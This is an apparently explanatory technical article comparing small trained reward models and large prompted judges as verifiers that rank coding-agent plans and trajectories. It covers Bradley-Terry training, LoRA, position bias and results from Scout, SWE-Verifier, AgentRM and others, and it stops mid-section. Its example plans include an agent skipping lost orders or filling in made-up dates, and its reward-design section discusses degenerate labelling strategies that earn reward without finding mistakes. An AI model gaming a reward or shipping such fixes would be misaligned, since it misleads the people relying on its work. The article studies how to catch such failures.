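# Small trained reward models versus large frozen judges for ranking agent plans

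## Agent plans, reward models and prompted judges

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, opening files, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Given the same task several times, an agent will often succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so a simple way to get better results is to generate several candidates and have a second model, called a verifier, choose among them. A developer can train a small language model on a few thousand judgements about which of two candidates was better, which produces a reward model. Or the developer can prompt a large general-purpose model to judge the candidates without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets), which makes it a frozen judge. A compromise is to keep the large model frozen and train a small number of extra parameters on the same judgements.

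### One repair, four plans

Take a shop whose order-export tool crashes whenever an order has no delivery date. The maintainer hands the fault to a coding agent, which drafts four plans before it touches any code:

- Plan A: write a test that reproduces the crash, find the line that formats the date, leave the field empty when there is no date, run the full test suite.
- Plan B: catch the error in the export loop and skip the order that caused it.
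- Plan C: fill in today's date wherever the delivery date is missing, then run the export once to check that it finishes.
- Plan D: move the whole export module to a new date library and update every file that uses it.

In this example, only Plan A would pass the project's tests. Plan B would lose orders, Plan C would introduce made-up data, and Plan D would break two other reports. The verifier must pick a plan using only the fault report and the four short plan texts.

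A plan is a proposed sequence of steps that a verifier judges before anything has run. *GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system that closely matches the example. The system drafts two to four plans, has a prompted model score each from 0 to 100, and executes only the highest-scoring one.

Verifiers can also be used while a plan is being carried out, or afterwards. As the agent carries out Plan A, a verifier can compare possible next actions, such as opening a file or running a test, before each step. Or the agent can carry out all four plans, and the verifier can compare the four finished records, called trajectories. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as a series of steps, each with a thought, an action and an observation that the environment returns. Its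 software-repair trajectories average 28 steps, and the longest trajectories in its full collection reach 200.

These choices differ a good deal in cost. Selecting among *n* finished trajectories requires *n* full runs plus the verifier, as Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE-VERIFIER*. Comparing actions adds only the extra candidate actions and the scoring. With the coding model MiniMax-M2.7, three full runs judged by that same model cost 3.5 times as much as one run. Comparing actions at about 3% of steps cost 1.09 times as much as one run, counting their small local verifier as free. Ranking plans should be cheap too, since a plan is short and the agent executes only one.

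The saving leaves the verifier with less information. Given only Plan B, it has to predict the missing orders, which it could find in the output if it had the trajectory. Most of the published evidence on trained and prompted verifiers concerns actions and finished trajectories, not plans. Despite its title, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, that compares whole trajectories, including tool outputs. The six earlier benchmarks the paper compares it with evaluate responses, tool calls or single steps.

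Much of the work on judging candidates before execution comes from machine-learning research, where a single experiment can occupy a processor for days. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), Foster, Al Omari and colleagues have a frozen model choose among plans and code that have not yet been run. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which of two research ideas will score better. The task is hard. On 18,438 pairs of machine-learning solutions in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked the better one 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Good results on trajectories therefore do not automatically carry over to plans, and may well overstate how well a verifier can judge four untested drafts.

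### From judgements to scores

The raw material for training is the pairwise judgement: a reviewer reads Plans A and C and marks A as better. To learn from that label, a model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, an old tool for ranking sports teams. Give every candidate a positive strength $u$, and let the chance that $i$ beats $j$ be its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $u = e^{s}$, where $s$ is the candidate's score, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_i}$ gives

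$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{u_i}{u_i + u_j} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring candidate, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Training looks for scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is a product, and maximising a product is the same as minimising the negative sum of its logarithms. With $s^{+}$ for the preferred candidate in each pair and $s^{-}$ for the other, the loss is

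$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(s^{+} - s^{-}).$$

Zhao (2026), in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this "logistic regression on reward differences". Logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, multiplies features by weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through $\sigma$. If a candidate's score is a weighted sum of its features, $s = \theta \cdot x$, then the score gap is $\theta \cdot (x^{+} - x^{-})$. Bradley–Terry training is then an ordinary logistic regression, with no constant term, on the differences between the two candidates' features.

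Adding 10 to the scores of all four plans changes no probability, so a score has no absolute meaning, and Plan A at 2.1 may still be a poor plan. Swapping the two candidates only flips the sign of the gap, so their order cannot affect the verdict. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that any transformation that keeps the order of the scores keeps the choice, so the size of the gap doesn't matter for picking a winner. Correct choices therefore don't establish that $\sigma$ of the gap is a trustworthy probability.

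Sun and colleagues also explain why the score has to be computed from the candidate's text. In the public chatbot rankings they describe, people had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times. That is over 26,000 comparisons per model, enough to estimate a separate score for each. But a reviewer will compare Plan A with another plan only once or twice, and nobody will see it again. A separate score for Plan A would not help with the next repair, so the model has to learn a function from text to score.

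This example of one update uses two features for each plan: how thoroughly it checks its work against the fault, and how short it is. Plan A has the values (1.0, 0.2) and Plan C has (0.4, 0.8). The starting weights are 0.5 for checking and 1.0 for brevity.

1. Plan A scores 0.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.7, and Plan C scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.0. The gap is −0.3.
2. The model therefore gives the reviewer's actual choice a probability of σ(−0.3) = 0.426, and the loss is −log 0.426 = 0.854.
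3. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.426) times the feature difference (0.6, −0.6), or about (−0.345, 0.345).
4. Subtracting the gradient, with a step size of 1, moves the weights to 0.845 and 0.655.
5. Plan A now scores 0.976 and Plan C 0.862. The probability of the reviewer's choice rises to 0.528 and the loss falls to 0.638.

This single label reversed the ranking and also made checking count for more in every other plan the model scores. The factor 1 − P controls the size of the step. If the model had already given Plan A a 95% chance, the same label would have moved each weight by only 0.03. Real training takes far smaller steps and averages them over many pairs.

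### Inside a small reward model

In practice nobody writes the features by hand. A reward model is typically a language model "whose text output is replaced by a single score" (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*). The language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its layers produce a vector of numbers for each token, 2,560 of them in a typical model of 4 billion parameters. Normally a large output matrix converts the last vector into one value for every token in the vocabulary, and those values determine the next word. The developer replaces that matrix with a single row of weights, the scalar head, which computes $s = \theta \cdot h$, where $h$ is the vector at the final token, the only position that draws on the entire task and plan. This is the weighted sum from the worked example, with 2,560 features instead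 of two.

Training the head alone leaves those features as they were. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory and gives a few thousand labels billions of numbers to adjust. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a middle course. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

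A square matrix with 2,560 rows holds about 6.55 million weights. At rank 16, $B$ has 2,560 rows and 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows and 2,560 columns, which makes 81,920 trainable numbers, or 1.25% of the original. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model, and the Bradley–Terry loss then adjusts $A$, $B$ and the head together. Afterwards the developer can add the product $BA$ into $W$, so scoring a plan takes no more computation than with the original $W$. Unlike training only the head, LoRA changes $h$ itself. If $h$ does not encode that skipping an order loses data, reweighting by the head cannot recover that information, but changing the earlier layers might.

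Some small trained verifiers produce more than a score. Zou and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter verifier writes a prediction of an action's effect and a rubric for judging the action before it gives the score. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier of the same size, to locate the first mistake in a trajectory, and then used it to score whole candidates.

### Prompting a frozen judge

A frozen judge needs only a prompt, with no training run. In pointwise prompting, the prompt contains the task and one candidate, and the judge returns a number. GRASP scores each plan this way in a separate context, so that flaws in one plan cannot affect another's score. *Blind Spots* (2026) uses pointwise prompting to score finished runs at a computer terminal. Its judge gets the task and the log of messages, commands and outputs, but not the agent's private reasoning, and writes a short analysis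 followed by a score between 0 and 1. The run with the highest score is selected, with ties broken at random.

Ties are a problem for this kind of scoring. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that standard judges produced ties 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. To reduce ties, they average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. A judge that puts 60% on a score of 15 and 40% on 16 then returns 15.4, where a standard judge would return 15.

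In pairwise prompting, the judge gets two candidates at once. Kwok and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert reviewer, give it the task, the criteria and both trajectories, and ask it to score each trajectory on a 20-level scale. Many other prompts ask only which candidate is better. Comparing every pair of the four repair plans takes six calls, while pointwise scoring takes four and a knockout like the one Foster and colleagues run takes three. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A over C, C over D and D over A, which is impossible when a model gives each plan a fixed score.

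Pairwise prompts have a better-known problem, position bias, in which the verdict depends on which candidate comes first. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) gave four small judges 534 pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the preferred answer in 31% to 50% of pairs, depending on the judge. Repeating the original order on a subset of 100 pairs changed no verdicts, so the changes were not random noise. On the pairs that flipped, the first verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance.

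It is less clear how far larger judges share the problem. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 language models they tested as judges hardly ever changed their verdict after a swap. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) likewise found the strongest position bias in small and cost-optimised models. But it measured the overall share of wins for one position, where leans in opposite directions cancel out, so a model can score low and still flip often. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), a swap flipped 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, neither of them a small model. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 reached 55.6% on one dataset. The results probably differ partly because the studies used different material. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds position bias mostly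 on pairs of nearly equal quality, and plans from one agent for the same small repair are likely to be that close.

It is therefore common to run both orders and average the results, or to accept a verdict only when the two runs agree. For the four plans, that means twelve calls. Kwok and colleagues make fewer calls by arranging the candidates in a random ring and comparing neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in first place and once in second. Averaging usually helps. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found that it raised average accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5% across 50 judges and eight benchmarks. But it removes only position bias. On a benchmark whose worse answers look better on the surface, averaging lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had been partly masking a bias towards longer answers.

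### Measuring a verifier

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the verifier ranks the candidate labelled better above the other. Suppose a reward model scores Plan C at 1.4, Plan A at 1.1, Plan D at 0.3 and Plan B at −0.6, and only Plan A succeeded. The model correctly orders two of the three pairs that compare Plan A with a failed plan, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%.

Best-of-N selection means generating N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Here N is four and Plan C has the highest score, but the repair fails even though two of the three comparisons were correct. Pairwise accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to the quality of the final choice.

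A verifier's gain means little without two reference points for the same pool of candidates, pass@1 and the oracle's success rate. Pass@1 is the success rate of one candidate picked at random, 25% in the example. The oracle is a perfect selector, which succeeds 100% of the time in the example because one of the four plans works. A useful verifier scores between the two. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, Zou and colleagues measured a success rate of 75.47% for MiniMax-M2.7 without a verifier and 82.20% for an oracle choosing from three runs, so no selector could have added more than about 6.7 percentage points. The oracle's success rate rises with the number and variety of candidates. When Kwok and colleagues pooled the runs of all the agents on the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard, it reached 98.9%.

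### Three positions

Rahman and colleagues use Scout to argue for small trained verifiers. They contend that spotting where an agent goes wrong is a learnable skill that large general models mostly lack. Kwok and colleagues favor frozen judges, arguing that trained reward models are tied to their training data and often fail in new domains, while a strong general model already judges well if one reads its scores finely enough. Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that a frozen model often holds better information about which answer people prefer than its verdict shows, and that a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations) can recover that information using a modest number of labels.

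"Small" here means roughly 0.4 to 8 billion parameters, "large" means tens of billions or more, and "a few thousand" labels means 1,000 to 10,000. Many comparisons change both size and training at once, but the two are separate choices. On Plan-RewardBench, for example, Wang and colleagues tested a trained reward model with 70 billion parameters, which averaged 69.2%, and a prompted model with 4 billion, which averaged 67.4%. Zou and colleagues trained on 30,000 action labels from 6,000 points in the agents' runs, so their dataset falls within the 1,000 to 10,000 range only if one counts points rather than labels.

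## The case for training a small verifier

Rahman and colleagues claim that finding an agent's mistakes is a skill models can learn, and that size alone does not give them this skill. They measured how well six large frozen judges find mistakes in trajectories and trained Scout to do the same. They then compared Scout with two of the large models at choosing among finished attempts.

### What large judges miss

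Their benchmark, TRAVERSE, contains 1,423 trajectories from software repair, terminal work and bioinformatics, with a total of 44,341 steps. Annotators marked the first mistake in every faulty run. To count as a mistake, a step had to commit the agent to something (reading a file does not), be wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and lead away from any route that could still solve the task. In the export repair, deciding to skip orders after reading that the export must contain all of them would count as a mistake. Two annotators reviewed each trajectory independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

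The first mistake matters because errors lead to more errors. In software repair, 3.0% of steps that follow a correct step are wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that follow a wrong one. On terminal tasks, the rates are 5.3% and 58.1%. Yet more than four in five failed runs end on a step that looks fine by itself, so a judge can learn little from the ending alone.

Each judge received the task, the whole trajectory and the definition of a mistake, and returned the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it found none. The table gives the results in percent. A run is faulty if the annotators found a mistake in it and sound otherwise. The rates for sound runs follow from the precision and recall that Rahman and colleagues report.

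| Judge | Exact first mistake, software | Exact first mistake, terminal | Faulty runs flagged, software | Faulty runs flagged, terminal | Sound runs flagged, software | Sound runs flagged, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 29.9 | 71 | 97 | 48 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1 | 32.2 | 62 | 93 | 34 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 24.6 | 32 | 92 | 17 | 51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 32.3 | 82 | 98 | 55 | 79 |
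| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 27.7 | 66 | 92 | 39 | 72 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 22.7 | 74 | 84 | 54 | 62 |

No judge found the exact step in more than a third of the software or terminal runs, but they often came close. Counting guesses within three steps raises GPT-5.5's rate on software repair from 21.9% to 48.7%. The faulty bioinformatics runs, which average under 12 steps, were easier, and GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 63.2% of them.

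The judges also tended to be too lenient or too harsh when deciding whether a run contained any mistake. On software repair, Opus 4.6 missed two thirds of the faulty runs, while GPT-5.5 caught most of them but also flagged more than half of the sound ones. On terminal tasks, all six judges, including Opus 4.6, flagged at least half of the sound runs, so a judge that is lenient on one kind of task can be harsh on another.

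Rahman and colleagues call this yes-or-no decision far easier than finding the step, and cite F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of up to 69.9% on software repair and 88.2% on terminal tasks. Flagging every run as faulty would score almost as high, with 67.5% on software repair, where 306 of the 600 runs are faulty, and 85.7% on terminal tasks, where 541 of 721 are. On software repair, only GPT-5.5 beats that baseline.

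These results don't measure how well the judges would rank plans. A judge that flags all four attempts at a repair can still give the best one the highest score. The gap between how often a judge flags faulty runs and how often it flags sound ones is a better hint of ranking ability. On terminal tasks, Opus 4.6 has the widest gap, at about 41 points, although it was among the worst at naming the exact step. Newer models have since overtaken all six. The table also includes no small untrained model, so it shows that being large was not enough but doesn't show that size makes no difference.

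### How Scout learns to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues built Scout on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. They prepared 2,416 trajectories with a label on every step, 74,739 labels in all, and trained on 1,904 of the trajectories. At about 31 labels per trajectory, the training set has roughly 59,000 step labels.

Scout's training labels mark each step of a single run as correct or incorrect. They don't compare pairs of runs, and training doesn't use the Bradley–Terry loss. Scout then ranks candidates by scoring each one separately. Its success is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn to judge agents, but weak evidence that a few thousand pairwise judgements would be enough to train one.

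Training had two stages. People had supplied or checked the labels, which mark the wrong steps but don't include reasons. The team therefore gave Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, each trajectory with the correct labels and had it write a step-by-step explanation. They regenerated any explanation whose verdicts did not match the labels, then fine-tuned all of Scout's weights on the results.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. Scout wrote four analyses of the same trajectory, and training made those that earned more than the group's average reward more likely. The obvious choices of reward fail because only about 9% of the steps are wrong.

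Rewarding an analysis only if every step label is right would leave a model with almost no rewards to learn from on long runs. For example, a model that labels each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get every label right in 21% of 30-step runs and 0.6% of 100-step runs.

Another is to average two recalls. Let $R_c$ be the share of the correct steps that Scout marks correct, and $R_i$ the share of the incorrect steps that it marks incorrect. Marking every step correct gives $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$, for an average of 0.5, without finding a single mistake. Rahman and colleagues multiply the two instead, which brings that strategy down to 0. The full reward is

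$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,V.$$

On a faulty run, $R_{\text{step}} = R_c \cdot R_i$. A sound run has no incorrect steps to find, so $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 if Scout marks every step as correct and 0 otherwise. $V$ is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains a mistake.

Suppose a 30-step run has three wrong steps and Scout writes these four analyses:

| Analysis | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Average | Product | Full reward |
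|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every step correct | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Marks every step incorrect | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Flags one step, which was fine | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Finds two mistakes, with three false alarms | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The average reward is 0.33, so training favours only the analysis that found real mistakes. Early in training, all four analyses may miss every mistake, which makes the product 0 for each of them. Without $V$, none would then score above the average, and Scout would learn nothing from the run. With $V$, an analysis that at least recognises the run as faulty scores higher than one that finds nothing wrong. Marking everything correct still earns the full reward on a sound run, but this doesn't help that strategy on faulty runs, because training compares only analyses of the same trajectory.

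### Scout as a selector

Rahman and colleagues tested how well Scout finds mistakes on 258 held-out software and terminal trajectories, 133 of them faulty. They report that Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger frontier models and was less biased towards either false alarms or missed mistakes. Their score tables include the six frontier judges but not Scout, so the evidence for Scout is stronger on selection.

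The localisation result also deserves somewhat less weight, because some of Scout's lead may come from having learned the annotators' habits. The annotators had to decide where a questionable step becomes a mistake, and they did not always agree. Scout was trained on tens of thousands of examples of these decisions, while a frozen judge had only a one-paragraph definition. The selection result does not have this problem, because the benchmark's own checks decide whether the chosen run succeeded.

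To select among finished candidates, Scout scored each one by its estimated probability that the run was correct. There were five candidates for each of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and about three for each of 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives success rates in percent, with single attempts by three agents for reference.

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
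| Scout selects | 90.2 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro selects | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash selects | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 81.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 81.8 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one attempt | 67.4 | 76.8 |

Scout beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by 5.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, or about 5 and 11 tasks. The comparison with Gemini 3 Flash may be more informative, since that model wrote the explanations Scout trained on. Scout beats Gemini 3 Flash by 9.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It can't have gained that lead by imitating Gemini 3 Flash's unaided judgement, so the labels and the reinforcement learning must have added something. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the lead is 0.6 points, or three tasks.

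The smaller gain on software repair has at least two possible causes. Rahman and colleagues point out that about three quarters of Scout's training trajectories came from terminal tasks. Another likely cause is that mistakes often don't predict outcomes in software repair, where a failing test lets an agent notice an error and fix it. In Rahman and colleagues' larger collection of runs, 44% of the solved software repairs contained a marked mistake, compared with 23% of the solved terminal tasks. Of the failed repairs, 50% had no single decisive mistake, compared with 43% of the failed terminal tasks. Even a verifier that found every mistake would therefore sometimes choose the wrong repair.

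Two gaps in the comparison matter more. First, the table omits the finer-grained frozen-judge scoring method from Kwok and colleagues, whose candidate pools the comparison uses. Second, Scout trained on runs from the same families of benchmarks, and the paper does not state whether the training data excluded the tasks used for selection. If Scout had trained on labelled runs of those tasks, it could have learned what a correct solution to each one looks like.

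BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, avoids that problem because Scout trained on no scientific trajectories. Scout chose among 16 candidates per task and raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%, a larger gain than any frontier verifier in the comparison achieved. The gain is modest, but it is the cleanest evidence that Scout learned something about agents' mistakes in general.

### The same model with and without training

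Scout's results don't show how well an untrained 4-billion-parameter model would have done. Zou and colleagues ran that control for SWE-Verifier, which they built on Qwen3.5-4B. Their verifier scores each action the agent proposes during a run and accepts it if the score clears a threshold. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, and the verifier picks the one with the highest score.

The training data came from 500 successful trajectories by two strong coding agents. At each step, the team sampled five possible actions from weaker and stronger models, discarded near-duplicates, and had GPT-5.6 score the rest, which produced the 30,000 action labels. Of the three trained versions, one writes no rubric before the score, one writes a rubric in the same call, and one writes it in a separate call. The control uses the unaltered Qwen3.5-4B in the same role. The table covers all 500 SWE-bench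 Verified tasks and compares success and steps in percent.

| Verifier | MiniMax-M2.7: success | Steps compared | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: success | Steps compared | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.47 ± 1.40 | 0 | 1.00× | 72.60 ± 0.53 | 0 | 1.00× |
| Untrained | 76.93 ± 1.21 | 12.61 | 1.20× | 73.60 ± 0.35 | 8.01 | 1.17× |
| Trained, score only | 76.93 ± 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.05× | 73.20 ± 0.35 | 3.94 | 1.11× |
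| Trained, rubric in same call | 76.87 ± 0.81 | 3.40 | 1.14× | 73.93 ± 1.03 | 3.54 | 1.08× |
| Trained, rubric in separate call | 77.20 ± 0.87 | 3.43 | 1.09× | 74.27 ± 1.01 | 3.59 | 1.13× |

The best trained version gained 1.73 points over MiniMax-M2.7 alone, and the untrained model gained 1.46. The 0.27-point difference is well within the error bars. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best trained version gained 1.67 points, the untrained model gained 1.00, and the score-only version did worse than the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the fairer test because Zou and colleagues used one common threshold for it, whereas for MiniMax-M2.7 they tuned each verifier's threshold on 202 of the same 500 tasks.

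Training made the verifier trigger requests for alternatives less often. On MiniMax-M2.7, the rate fell from 12.6% of steps with the untrained model to 3.4% with the best trained version, while the success rate stayed about the same. This reduction is useful, but it is a different benefit from ranking candidates better.

Two further experiments on the 202 tasks support the same conclusion. In the first, Zou and colleagues kept the trained score-only verifier as the gate, which decides when to compare alternatives, and let MiniMax-M2.7 choose among them. At a threshold of 0.2, success was 73.27% when MiniMax-M2.7 chose and 71.95% when the small verifier chose. At 0.3, the rates were 72.61% and 71.95%. MiniMax-M2.7 did better at similar total cost, but the differences are smaller than the error bars of 2.0 to 3.8 points. In the second, which used the untrained gate at 0.3, the small model did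 better, with 71.95% success against 70.13% for MiniMax-M2.7.

In the other experiment, Zou and colleagues raised the threshold until the trained score-only verifier compared alternatives at every step. The agent's success rate fell from 72.28% to 67.16%, slightly below the 68.48% it reached with no verifier. Constant use hurt the untrained model's results less. They suggest the trained verifier did worse because its training groups mixed actions from weak and strong models and left out near-duplicates, while in use all the candidates come from one agent and may differ only slightly. Four plans from one agent for one small repair would pose the same problem.

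A comparison of two 8-billion-parameter models favours training more clearly. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, prompted as a judge. Their training labels came from a tree search. From a given point in a task, an agent tried several next actions and played them out to the end, and the average final reward became the value of that point. The reward model learned to predict these values for online shopping, household chores and simple science experiments.

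They then tested the trained reward model and the prompted judge on pairs of states from six tasks that the reward model had not trained on. The states in each pair differed by more than 0.3 in the share of the task completed, so one was clearly further along. The trained model was more accurate on four of the six tasks, by 94.7% to 65.8% on a maze, 77.0% to 65.7% on a grid-world task, 64.9% to 46.0% on text adventures and 57.9% to 42.1% on operating tools. The prompted judge was more accurate on planning puzzles, by 70.7% to 65.4%, and on querying tools, by 81.4% to 72.9%. The judge was given both states together, while the trained model scored each one separately.

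The trained model was also better than the prompted judge at selecting among attempts. Averaged over nine tasks, a single attempt scored 52.7, while choosing the best of five scored 52.1 with the prompted judge and 61.5 with the trained model. A version trained on only 4,000 states reached 57.6. The same reward model also raised the score of a Llama-3-70B agent from 62.4 to 74.9, which shows that a verifier can be far smaller than the agent whose work it ranks. But Xia and colleagues used a weak judge by current standards, and their study does not show that a small trained model beats a large prompted one.

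### When tests supply the labels

Scout needed human annotation, and SWE-Verifier needed a strong teacher model. If tasks come with automatic tests, a developer can get labels much more cheaply by running an agent many times and recording which runs pass. Pan, Wang and colleagues helped establish this approach in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2025). They collected 2,438 real Python repair tasks with working test suites, and trained a verifier on 2,636 agent runs, half successful and half failed. The verifier learned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a run had solved the task. Its score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

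With this verifier choosing among 16 candidates, success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. An oracle would have reached 42.8%, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain. Agents then were much weaker than today's, which left far more room for a selector to help.

The verifier's performance depended heavily on which runs it was trained on. Pan and colleagues compared training on runs by their own agent, runs by Claude and GPT models, and a mixture of the two. With eight candidates, the mixture reached about 27%. Training only on their own agent's runs gave a moderate improvement, while training only on the other models' runs levelled off around 22%, barely above a single attempt. A developer who trains only on other models' runs may therefore gain very little. The training method also mattered, with LoRA reaching 29.8% and full fine-tuning 27.2%.

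Their main verifier had 32 billion parameters, too many to count as small here. When they trained 7-billion and 32-billion versions for a different agent framework, the smaller one's results stopped improving after four candidates, while the larger one's were still improving at eight. Size alone may not make a model good at judging agents, but it still seems to help among trained verifiers.

A 7-billion-parameter verifier did much better on medical programming tasks such as querying patient databases. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentGym*, trained it on 2,742 trajectories from GPT-4.1-mini and 2,939 from the agent they wanted to improve, again with a balance of successes and failures. Using the verifier to choose among 16 candidates raised success from 17.0% to 41.7%, while perfect selection would have reached 45.0%. The verifier therefore achieved 88% of the possible gain, compared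 with about half for the SWE-Gym verifier.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The successful runs that Xu and colleagues collected from GPT-4.1-mini averaged about nine turns. A failed database query often leaves an error message or an implausible result in the record, while a software repair can look finished and still break something in another file. Both studies compared their verifiers with an oracle, not with a large prompted judge, so they show that a verifier trained on test results can select well, but not that prompting would have done worse.

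### A small model inside a large judge

A small trained model can also take over part of a large judge's work. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, a judge for agents that use websites. These agents' trajectories can run to more than 100 screenshots. WebJudge lists the task's requirements, describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, then uses the relevant screenshots to decide whether the agent succeeded. If a large model does every step, the number of calls to it grows with the number of screenshots.

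In WebJudge-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model processes the screenshots. Xue and colleagues trained it on descriptions and ratings from four larger models. A large model still lists the requirements and gives the verdict, in two calls per trajectory. On 300 tasks attempted by six agents, WebJudge-7B agreed with human annotators 87.0% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the fully prompted version using o4-mini and 83.6% using GPT-4o. The training data included runs from three of the six agents, but WebJudge-7B also beat the o4-mini version on each of the other three, by 1.0 to 2.6 points.

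The order changed on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent trajectories from five other benchmarks. Xue and colleagues measured precision, the share of a judge's accepted runs that had succeeded. The o4-mini version reached 82.0%, WebJudge-7B 75.7% and the GPT-4o version 73.7%. But the o4-mini version also rejected many successful runs, so its estimates of the agents' success rates were off by 10.5 points on average, compared with 6.0 for WebJudge-7B. Precision matters more for picking one run to keep, which favours the untrained o4-mini version. Either way, WebJudge-7B is evidence for training a small model to prepare the material, but it provides little evidence on whether a small model could give the verdict.

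### Judging before the result is known

None of these verifiers was trained on whole plans. The closest is the 8-billion-parameter model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, which compares research ideas before anyone tries them. But SWE-Verifier judges actions before they run, and the method Zou and colleagues used to train it could work for plans. They executed every candidate action and gave GPT-5.6 the results. GPT-5.6 then scored each action and wrote a prediction of its outcome, phrased as if the outcome were still unknown. SWE-Verifier was trained to produce those scores and predictions from the history and the proposed action, without the results.

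AgentRM is also somewhat encouraging. Its reward model already judged each state without the result of the latest action. When Xia and colleagues also removed the results of all earlier actions, the average score with best-of-five selection fell only from 61.5 to 61.2. Removing the agent's reasoning instead gave 61.1, and removing both gave 58.3. Most of the useful information is evidently in the actions alone. However, these actions are not quite like a plan, because the agent chose each one after seeing the result of the previous one. A repeated command or a sudden change of direction therefore shows that something went wrong, while Plan B has no such traces before anyone runs it.

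To apply the SWE-Verifier recipe to plans, a developer would carry out all four repairs, use the tests to determine which ones worked, and train on the fault report and the plan texts alone. Labeling would take more computation, because each plan requires a full run, while each action required replaying only one step. A good plan can also fail through careless execution, so a reliable label might require several runs of the same plan.

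## The case for a large judge left as it is

Collecting a few thousand labels is expensive if each one takes a full run. A frozen judge needs no labels and can start on a new kind of task as soon as somebody writes the prompt. Its weakness is the error rate that Rahman and colleagues measured. Kwok and colleagues argue that part of this weakness comes from how developers read a judge's output. A judge may slightly favour the better run, but rounding to a whole-number score erases the difference. Their method, LLM-as-a-Verifier, is meant to preserve that difference.

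### From one score to a ranking

Suppose the agent has carried out Plans A and C for the export repair, and a frozen judge compares the two runs. LLM-as-a-Verifier works as follows:

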